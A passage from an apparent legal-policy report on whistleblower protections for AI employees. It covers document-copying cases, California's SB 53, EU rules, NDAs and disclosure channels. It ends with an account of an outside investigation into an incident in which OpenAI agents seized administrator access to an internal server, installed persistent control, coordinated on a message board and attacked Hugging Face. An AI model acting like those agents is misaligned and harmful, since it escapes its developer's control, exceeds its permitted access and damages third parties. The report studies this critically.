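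Her case, *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp*, reached the state's Supreme Court, where Justice Hoens (2010) wrote for the majority. The court weighed seven factors. Most were close to those in *Niswander*, but the court added the disruption a disclosure might cause to the business and the broad purposes of anti-discrimination law. Littler (2010), an employers' law firm, explained that it counts in the employee's favour to have found a document in the ordinary course of work rather than by rummaging for it. The court also considered why the employee had copied the document instead of describing it to a lawyer, who could then request it.

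The court held that the law did not protect Quinlan's copying, even of the appraisal, and that the company could have fired her for it. But the law did protect her lawyers' use of the appraisal, and the jury had found that this was why the company fired her. She kept a verdict of about $8.7 million before interest, more than half of it in punitive damages, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*. The judges split five to two, and Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) called the test "murky". That criticism is fair, because an employee deciding whether to copy a page can't know how a court will weigh seven factors years later. Curtiss-Wright might also have avoided the verdict by firing her before her lawyers used the appraisal.

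For most AI researchers, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Cafasso* matters more, because it binds the federal courts in California. Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at a General Dynamics subsidiary that makes military technology. She suspected that the company was hiding inventions that the Army had a contractual right to use. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied nearly eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages, for a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. She chose files by name without opening them, and testified that when something looked relevant, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The files included the company's communications with its lawyers, other contractors' trade secrets, and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

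The company sued Cafasso for breaking a confidentiality agreement that barred her from taking such materials off the premises without written consent. She asked the court to create an exception for people exposing fraud. Judge Ronald Gould (2011), in *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems*, saw "some merit" in the idea but did not decide whether to adopt it, because no sensible exception would cover "vast and indiscriminate" copying. Anyone relying on such an exception, he wrote, would have to show why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim. Cafasso's contact with government investigators didn't excuse the scale of her copying. She lost and had to pay some of the company's legal fees. Her fraud suit also failed, because her complaint did not identify any false claim for government money.

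Six years later, a judge in San Diego considered the question that Gould had left open. Charles Matthew Erhart was an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank who reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and to the bank's main federal regulator. He sent confidential files to his personal Gmail account, printed audit reports and customers' account details, and downloaded more material to his own computer and a USB drive. He also emailed a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers to his mother for safekeeping. Erhart later sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times covered the suit the next day, the share price of the bank's parent company fell by 30%, and the bank countersued.

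In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc*, the bank asked Judge Cynthia Bashant (2017) to reject thirteen of Erhart's whistleblower defences before trial. She rejected four because the laws he cited contained no whistleblower protection and two as duplicates, but let the other seven proceed. She held that the bank could not enforce the confidentiality agreement over what he had told the government, and noted that an SEC rule forbids anyone to use such an agreement to impede communication with the commission about possible securities violations.

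Bashant found that courts had split over the copying of documents. She concluded that an exception for whistleblowers had merit, because they often need documents to support their allegations. Erhart had sworn that each document related to a specific allegation and that he had opened every one in the course of his job. Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, gives these statements as her reasons for letting the defence go forward. The bank contended that he had leaked information to damage it as much as possible and to help investors betting against its shares, Courthouse News reported.

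A defendant may still argue a defence that survives at this stage, but it has not yet succeeded. In March 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled again, in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), and granted each side only part of what it wanted. In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million in his own suit against the bank. Judge Bashant's reasoning is the most encouraging for a careful whistleblower in California, but other judges don't have to follow it.

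### Pretextual theft and lost evidence

Employers fear that thieves could use any exception for whistleblowers just as easily. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia warned that if courts allowed such an exception, employees would "feel free to haul away proprietary documents", knowing that they could later claim to need them for a lawsuit. Both Gould and Bashant quoted the passage. The worry is reasonable in AI because engineers move easily to rival companies. Honest employees can also do harm by taking documents. Erhart's mother had no legitimate reason to have strangers' Social Security numbers, and a personal email account is much easier to break into than an AI developer's systems.

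Employees worry that evidence they leave behind will not be available later. Loftus's lawyer said he had secured the papers to prevent their destruction. Erhart feared the same, and said the bank had repeatedly told its auditors not to put suspected illegality in writing. The New Jersey court accepted that Quinlan had some basis for believing the company would not have produced the appraisal in discovery. Whistleblowers Blog's *New Jersey Supreme Court Answers a Document Dilemma* complained that companies can forbid employees to take any document home, even for a court or the police, and then fire or sue anyone who does.

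Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, which should deter companies from doing it, but records can still be lost through routine business. Companies delete old logs on a schedule and retire models, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An employee who expects a particular record to be deleted before a regulator can ask for it has a much better reason to copy it than one who only distrusts management.

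Courts are divided, but judges have tended to allow selective copying. In *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012), which favoured the employees, the court emphasised that the whistleblowers had taken only documents relevant to the alleged fraud. Protecting only selective copying is a sensible compromise, because the employer's strongest complaints are about how much was copied and where the files went, and it can often establish both from its own security logs. But it leaves employees with weaker evidence, because copying enough transcripts to explain a failure starts to resemble the bulk copying in *Cafasso*.

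### The European rules

Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) requires courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Because misconduct need not be illegal, the article might well cover the dangerous but lawful release in LawAI's example. It does not limit who may receive the secret, so it could also protect disclosure to a journalist. A company can still contest the employee's motive, much as American employers do.

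Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive (2019) protects a person who reports a breach under the directive from liability for acquiring or accessing the information, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". According to the preamble, this covers people who copy documents or take them off the premises in breach of contract, and can cover someone who reads a co-worker's emails. National criminal law still governs hacking and physical trespass.

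The directive protects an employee who takes documents only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach, and they remain liable for acts that were unrelated to the report or unnecessary for revealing the breach. The breach must also be of EU law in one of the fields the directive covers, which include product safety and network security. The AI Act extends the protection to reports of infringements of the Act itself. Each member state applies the directive through its own legislation, and some treat certain kinds of trade-secret copying as a crime. It is uncertain when such copying would count as a self-standing offence.

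At least formally, a researcher in Paris has a clearer right to copy a safety report than a researcher in San Francisco. The EU Whistleblower Directive never took effect in Britain, so it doesn't protect Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### One report or the whole drive

Suppose two safety researchers, Rosa and Martin, work for a frontier developer in California. The company has announced that its new model passed a test of whether it would help with cyberattacks. Both have read an internal report showing that it failed, and they suspect the announcement broke the law. Rosa copies that report and gives it to a lawyer, who passes it in confidence to a state official. Martin copies the team's entire shared drive, including training code and colleagues' personal details, and sends it to the same official by the same route. In the last row of the table, they instead work in an EU country and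 report to an authority there.

| Legal question | Rosa: one report | Martin: whole drive | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the federal immunity cover the handover? | Yes, if reporting was her only purpose | Perhaps for the relevant files; the rest suggest another purpose | Rosa: settled by the statute's wording. Martin: a guess |
| Does it cover the copying? | Probably | Doubtful | Guesses |
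| Can the company win a suit for breach of contract? | Probably not | Probably yes | Rosa: a guess, resting mainly on *Erhart*. Martin: close to settled after *Cafasso* |
| Can the company lawfully fire them for copying? | Unclear | Probably yes | Rosa: a guess. Martin: likely, but the leading cases concern discrimination |
| Would the immunity apply if they suspected no violation of law? | No | No | Settled by the statute's wording |
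| Would EU law protect the copying? | Yes, if she reasonably thought the report necessary to reveal a breach | Only for the files he needed | The text is fairly clear; its application to AI records is a guess |

Most of the factors in *Niswander* and *Quinlan* favor Rosa. She found the report through her work, it is directly relevant, and it went only to people with a duty to protect it. Her case is weaker on alternatives, which both courts asked about, because she could have given the official the report's title and date and left the state to demand it. She would need a reason to think this would fail, such as a deletion schedule or an official with no power to compel the company to produce anything.

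Martin may be just as sincere, and his drive may contain the transcripts that explain why the model failed. But he can't easily show that he needed the training code, and he has exposed colleagues who did nothing wrong. If he had an offer from a rival, his employer could plausibly accuse him of theft, and like Loftus he might have to answer the accusation in court before the immunity helped him.

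Rosa could also lose her protection if the facts were slightly different. If she sent the report to a newspaper as well, the federal immunity would not cover that disclosure, however serious the failure. If she opened the report with a colleague's password, she might face a criminal charge, and trade-secret immunity would not protect her from it. If she emailed the report to her personal account before taking it to the lawyer, she would be doing something close to what Erhart did, and his right to do it was still in dispute years after he had left the bank.

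## Whom an employee may tell, and what protects them

If Rosa makes her only report to a state official through a lawyer, federal law probably shields her from a trade-secret suit, but it doesn't stop her employer from firing her. To be protected from firing, she needs a law against retaliation, and whether one applies depends on what she reports, where she works and whom she tells.

### California's two laws

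California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The employee can tell a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The section doesn't cover contractors or dangers that break no law.

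SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, fills part of that gap by making some safety failures illegal. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow the safety framework it publishes, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that breaching those duties violates the law, so section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports a breach. An engineer who knows that a model failed a test the company claims it passed can now report that to the state attorney general.

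SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The enacted text, reproduced by FindLaw, requires that the danger to the public be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

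This second protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the phrase could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide which.

The OpenAI responders who investigated the June 27 alert would probably have counted as covered employees. But an agent misusing an internal server falls far short of a billion dollars of damage, and their own colleagues had advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They would have had an easier case if they had known that OpenAI was breaking a specific promise in its safety framework. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current law would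 protect an employee who foresaw the July break-out and warned the government.

SF Public Press compared drafts of SB 53 and found that amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025 cut the protected group from any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer to employees in safety roles. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the change "concerning". When the newspaper asked who had requested the amendments, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name anyone.

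Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, defended the result. He argued that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would abuse it, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid public disputes. Wiener defended the law by saying that it protects reports about safety practices that are not illegal, which he called a bold new step. The newspaper replied that federal laws for aviation, railways and the car industry have done this for years and also cover contractors.

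Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is weak, because the only outsiders on SB 53's list are the attorney general and federal authorities, and letting contractors report to them would not make the information public. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour. SB 53 does protect employees before harm occurs, although the newspaper's comparison table suggests otherwise. The law covers a foreseeable risk, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. At least one change to the bill also widened it, by lowering the threshold for harm. An earlier draft, which LawAI described in its older guide to such legislation, set it at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

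### Protection outside California

New York's Labor Law section 740 is simpler and in most ways broader. It protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report either a suspected violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as when they reasonably expect a supervisor to destroy evidence. When New York passed its own frontier AI law in December 2025, legislators left whistleblower protection to this existing statute.

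Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers only through separate laws on particular subjects. The most useful one for AI employees is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher at Google could rely on it to report that the company misled investors about a failed safety test, but not to report that it ran a dangerous test badly.

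The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and board members, as well as any of their relatives who suffer retaliation at work. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, under Article 87 of that act. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers dangers to health and safety as well as crimes, so Google DeepMind's London staff can be protected without finding a violation of the law.

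The table shows how far these laws protect someone from retaliation, depending on whom they tell.

| Recipient | California | New York | US federal law | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or executive | Yes, for a suspected violation of law; safety staff also for a catastrophic risk | Yes, for a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger | Only on certain subjects, such as shareholder fraud | Yes, for a breach of the EU laws covered |
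| Internal hotline | Same; large developers must provide an anonymous one | Probably the same | Same | Yes |
| Board member | Probably the same | Probably the same | Probably the same | Yes, if the internal channel includes the board |
| Regulator or attorney general | Yes | Yes, normally after telling the employer | Yes, on those subjects | Yes |
| Legislator | Clearest for an official inquiry | Yes | Yes, under some statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley | Usually treated as going public |
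| Outside assessor | No | No | No | Only on the conditions for going public |
| Journalist | No | No | No, for most private employees | Yes, on certain conditions |

### Managers and executives

Telling a manager is the natural first step, but no law makes the manager act on what they hear. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring had emailed top executives, and New York Times reporters saw the emails (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives put the release schedule first. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), which reproduces the start of the article, notes that no new security measures followed, according to the workers.

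*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising concerns, but he acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. This doesn't really answer the complaint, since the two employees had already reached people more senior than a hotline would normally reach.

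The warnings were about monitoring in general, so acting on them might not have prevented the attack. But OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have raised an alert before the breach, which suggests that the two employees had identified a weakness that mattered. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had complained internally about the company's security practices even earlier, before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

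An internal warning can still be useful after managers reject it. The emails showed, better than any testimony from memory could have, that executives had heard the concern and how they had answered it. The public found out only because somebody let a reporter see the emails.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, weeks after she had objected to the launch of a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, citing a Wall Street Journal report, write that OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. They also report that she flatly denies discriminating against anyone.

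The timing looks suspicious, but it would be the same if OpenAI had received a genuine complaint that month. To tell whether the suspicion is justified, an outsider would need to know when the complaint came in, who prompted it, how the company investigated it, and how it had treated other people accused of similar conduct. OpenAI holds those records, and it owes some confidentiality to the man who complained, if there was one.

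California's rules of proof are fairly generous to employees. Under SB 53, an employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Section 1102.5 works the same way. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, also recommends copying a California rule that presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report. An employer can rebut the presumption by offering a legitimate reason.

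The generous rules of proof help only employees whose reports the law protects. An objection to adult mode would qualify under section 1102.5 only if the executive reasonably believed that the product would break a law, and adult mode would be very hard to describe as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. So a company could, in principle, openly fire someone for an objection like hers.

Ganz and Koch identify another difficulty, which lawyers call "duty speech". Safety researchers report problems as part of their ordinary work, and in some states an employer can argue that such reports do not count as whistleblowing.

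Employees also have a lot to lose while they wait for a court. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. Courts can probably award lost equity, but the statutes don't mention it. A foreign employee whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country before the case is over. SB 53 does let an employee ask a court for a temporary order, and the company can't suspend that order by appealing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI contrasts with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit for damages might deter a company with revenue above $500 million, but LawAI observes that such a small fine won't.

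### Hotlines and boards

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. This makes it harder for a manager to keep a warning from the board, because the board will see it within three months.

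But the duty applies only to reports that go through the channel. An email to an executive, like those the two OpenAI employees sent, doesn't have to reach the board. LawAI also noted that an employee may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore have no claim for retaliation if their name gets out.

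How well a channel works also depends on who runs it. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy in December 2025 for being vague about protections and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. Anthropic was then about to publish its own policy. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about theirs. Ganz and Koch want reporting channels to be independent of executives and lawyers, preferably under the board.

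Companies have a practical interest in making the channels work. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, wrote that almost all of them had tried an official channel before contacting the press. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, argues that good channels also catch problems while they are small. One company, which he declined to name, responded to his campaign for published policies by sending AIWI a letter demanding that it stop.

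Almost no data exist on how often AI employees use these channels and protections. Koch asked companies to publish the number of internal reports and what became of them, but OpenAI had not committed to doing so by December 2025. Some figures may become available from 2027, when SB 53 requires the state attorney general to start publishing annual anonymised totals of the reports employees make under the act.

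### Thirty cases from other industries

Without figures from AI companies, the best evidence on what happens to whistleblowers comes from elsewhere. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave ranges where the record was unclear.

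Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it. Most made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, including 20% to 30% who lost their jobs unjustly, and about half suffered career damage. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported, which fits the experience of the two OpenAI employees.

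Because the sample contains famous cases in which somebody came forward, the figures can't show how often people stay silent or how often a quiet internal report solves the problem. The sample's rate of retaliation is probably higher than the rate for whistleblowers in general, since a dismissal helps make a case famous. No AI developer appears in the sample, and 43% of the cases involved governments. The finding that people shift from internal to external reporting is more reliable, because Beri and Baker found the same pattern in earlier research that didn't rely on famous cases.

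Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to the sampling, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, and recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports. They also want it to pay rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The office would need enough staff to read the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people.

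### Regulators and gag terms

A covered employee in California can report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, who also runs a whistleblower hotline. But LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The report might therefore lead to no action, even if the employee keeps their job.

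The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets whistleblowers send evidence securely and anonymously. The protection under Article 87 was not due to begin until months later. EU rules normally require the body that receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. The American laws mostly lack such deadlines. An employee in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about a model on sale in Europe, but European law would do little to protect them if a Californian employer then fired them.

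Protection from retaliation is much weaker if a contract can take it away. LawAI warns in its older guide that a company can neutralise a whistleblower law with a broad NDA unless the law makes such terms unenforceable. The best-known rule against such terms is SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

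The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of an agreement alone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed it. In 2023 the SEC also penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. That case matters for AI companies that are also privately held, and it explains why people who objected to OpenAI's old agreements complained to the SEC in 2024.

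The rule protects communication only with the SEC and only about securities. An employee could use it to report a failed safety test only if they suspected that the company had misled investors about the test. California's rules address safety reports more directly. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce any contract or policy that stops a covered employee from making a report the act protects. It also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5. The developer must tell covered employees about these rights, for example in a yearly written notice. The EU directive and the British act also override contract terms that would prevent a protected report.

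All of these rules leave the rest of the NDA in force, so it can still stop an engineer from telling a friend at another laboratory what the engineer is free to tell the attorney general.

### Legislators and the bills before Congress

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate committee in September 2024 about the company's exit agreements. Testimony at a hearing is the safest way to inform a legislator, because section 1102.5 covers information given to a public body holding an inquiry. A private conversation with a congressional aide is less certain to be protected, because SB 53 covers reports to "a federal authority" and a court might not count a single member of Congress as one. New York's law expressly covers reports to legislators and their staff.

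Several proposals in Congress would give employees of AI companies clearer rights. The main one is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The House version, as given on congress.wiki (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), also covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, consider the Grassley bill the strongest of the proposals. They note that it would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, where the public rarely learns the evidence.

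In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Congress passes that bill nearly every year, so this was probably the proposal's best chance of becoming law. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

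Obernolte and Trahan developed the draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which followed on July 23. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission is surprising because Obernolte had sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill a year earlier. ARI also warned that the act would override state laws on catastrophic risk immediately, while the outside checks meant to replace them would take years to set up. If the act displaced SB 53's duties, Californian employees would have fewer violations to report.

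None of these proposals had become law by the autumn of 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so it may decide on Grassley's amendment before the year ends. The separate bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

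### Journalists

American law gives an AI company's employees almost no protection for talking to a reporter, apart from some rights to discuss pay and working conditions. Many do it anyway, usually without giving their names. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as concerning AI safety. That was more than all the named cases it had documented over almost a decade. Because the cases were selected, they can't show how common anonymous disclosure is, but they suggest that the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker are a poor guide to how AI employees behave.

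Some of these leaks had clear effects. In August 2025 Reuters published the contents of a Meta policy document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation opened.

The effects of the xAI leaks in 2026 are harder to establish. On February 2 the Washington Post reported that safety teams at X and xAI had repeatedly warned managers that the companies' AI tools could produce sexual images of children, and that the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. Its sources were more than half a dozen former employees, who disclosed internal documents. AIWI says the leaks led to a French police raid on the company's offices within days and wider criminal investigations in several countries, and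 gave regulators key evidence. The article probably did not cause the raid, because Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since early 2025 and police rarely organise a search that quickly. But the documents may well have helped investigators already at work, because they showed that managers had been warned.

California law gives anonymous sources some protection, mostly by protecting the reporters they talk to. The leading case is *O'Grady v. Superior Court*, which a state appeals court decided in 2006. Two websites had published details of an unreleased Apple product, and Apple tried to find out who had leaked them by demanding records from the publishers and from one site's email provider. The court held that the sites' operators were journalists under the state's shield law, even though they published only online, and that they could keep their sources secret. It also held that a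 federal privacy law barred the email provider from handing over the messages. Apple's claim that the leak contained trade secrets did not change the result.

But the court ruled this way partly because Apple had not done enough to find the leaker by other means, such as questioning its employees under oath. An employer may still search its own systems, and AI companies are unusually well equipped to do so. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team had fed news articles into a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, to work out which employees could have seen the leaked material. *O'Grady* would not stop a company from firing a source it identified this way.

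The EU's Whistleblower Directive sometimes protects employees who go to the press. It covers public disclosure if the employee has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also covers an employee who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

Ganz and Koch do not recommend a right like this for the United States, although they acknowledge that international best practice includes one for grave dangers and for wrongdoing that nobody has addressed. They say it would be "unprecedented in the US", which is an argument about what legislators will accept. It isn't quite accurate, because federal employees have such a right for unclassified information that no statute forbids them to disclose. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal fired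 for telling a reporter about cuts to security on flights. Ganz and Koch are broadly right about the precedents for private companies, but a stronger reason for caution is that a newspaper has no duty to keep a trade secret, and a published transcript of a dangerous failure could teach others to repeat it. The EU's conditions deal with the first problem better than the second, because an employee who is right about the danger may still misjudge which details are safe to print.

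### Outside assessors

An employee might reasonably prefer to tell an outside evaluator such as METR, which would understand a failed test better than most reporters or state officials. But neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists evaluators among the people an employee may tell. An employee who gives an evaluator an internal document without permission is in roughly the same legal position as one who gives it to a newspaper, but without the benefit of the reporter's shield law. The evaluator's staff have little protection either. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation, even though a developer can stop hiring them.

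The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show how much the scope of an employer's permission can matter. Korbak says his job included talking to METR. If he is right, his protection came from OpenAI's permission. He and the company now disagree about how far that permission went.

AIWI offers a cautious alternative called Third Opinion, which lets an insider anonymously ask an independent expert a question without revealing confidential information. The answer can help the insider decide whether a worry is serious enough to report. But the insider can't show the expert the transcript that would settle the matter, which an evaluator will normally see only if the company agrees to share it.

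## The outside investigation carried out inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. No authority had ordered OpenAI to do this, and Platformer described the access as voluntary. The investigators' 91-page report is the best public evidence of how much outsiders can learn when a company shows them its records but sets the terms.

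Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt, whose chats with OpenAI staff came up again in the October dismissals, came from Redwood Research and worked under contract to METR. They took no payment, but they used OpenAI's models for free to analyse the data, and they estimated that this free use was worth about $400,000.

### What METR wanted and what it got

On July 28, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of how a proper investigation should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and thought a narrower one, which is what OpenAI agreed to, could establish basic facts sooner.

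| What METR said a thorough inquiry needs | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the attacking agents, but not the research model that made up nearly all the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from July 7 to July 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; training was out of scope |
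| Experiments that remove some training data to see what changes | None; training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

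The investigators could study the agents' conduct in detail, but the agreement excluded three of METR's questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated.

OpenAI also set the period that the investigation covered. The period formally began on June 26, when agents first gained administrator access to the internal server, but METR saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board. Nearly all the records METR saw come from July 7 to July 13, the dates that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave for the period.

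OpenAI attested that the investigators were missing no critical steps from the days in between. But OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that agents had spent those days installing software that gave them lasting control of the server. The June 27 alert and OpenAI's response to it also fall in that gap. OpenAI could argue that none of this led directly to the attack on Hugging Face, because it rebuilt the server first. That may be right, but an outside investigator would normally want to make that judgement themselves.

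### Three visits

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days, and if it had stopped there the report would have been much worse.

The investigators began their first visit on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day they also got the full set of 1.2 million entries, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators couldn't tell how much that search had missed. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

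On August 3 the outside investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data and said they were willing to publish with the existing data if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose to use the existing data because collecting everything would take substantial extra time, and invited them back on August 5 and 6.

During that visit they estimated how much activity was missing from their transcripts by picking messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and could trace roughly 30%, so more than two thirds of the activity was missing.

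OpenAI then invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the address of the main message board. The investigators repeated their test with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That conclusion is slightly generous, because one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%, but even 95% is far above the earlier 30%.

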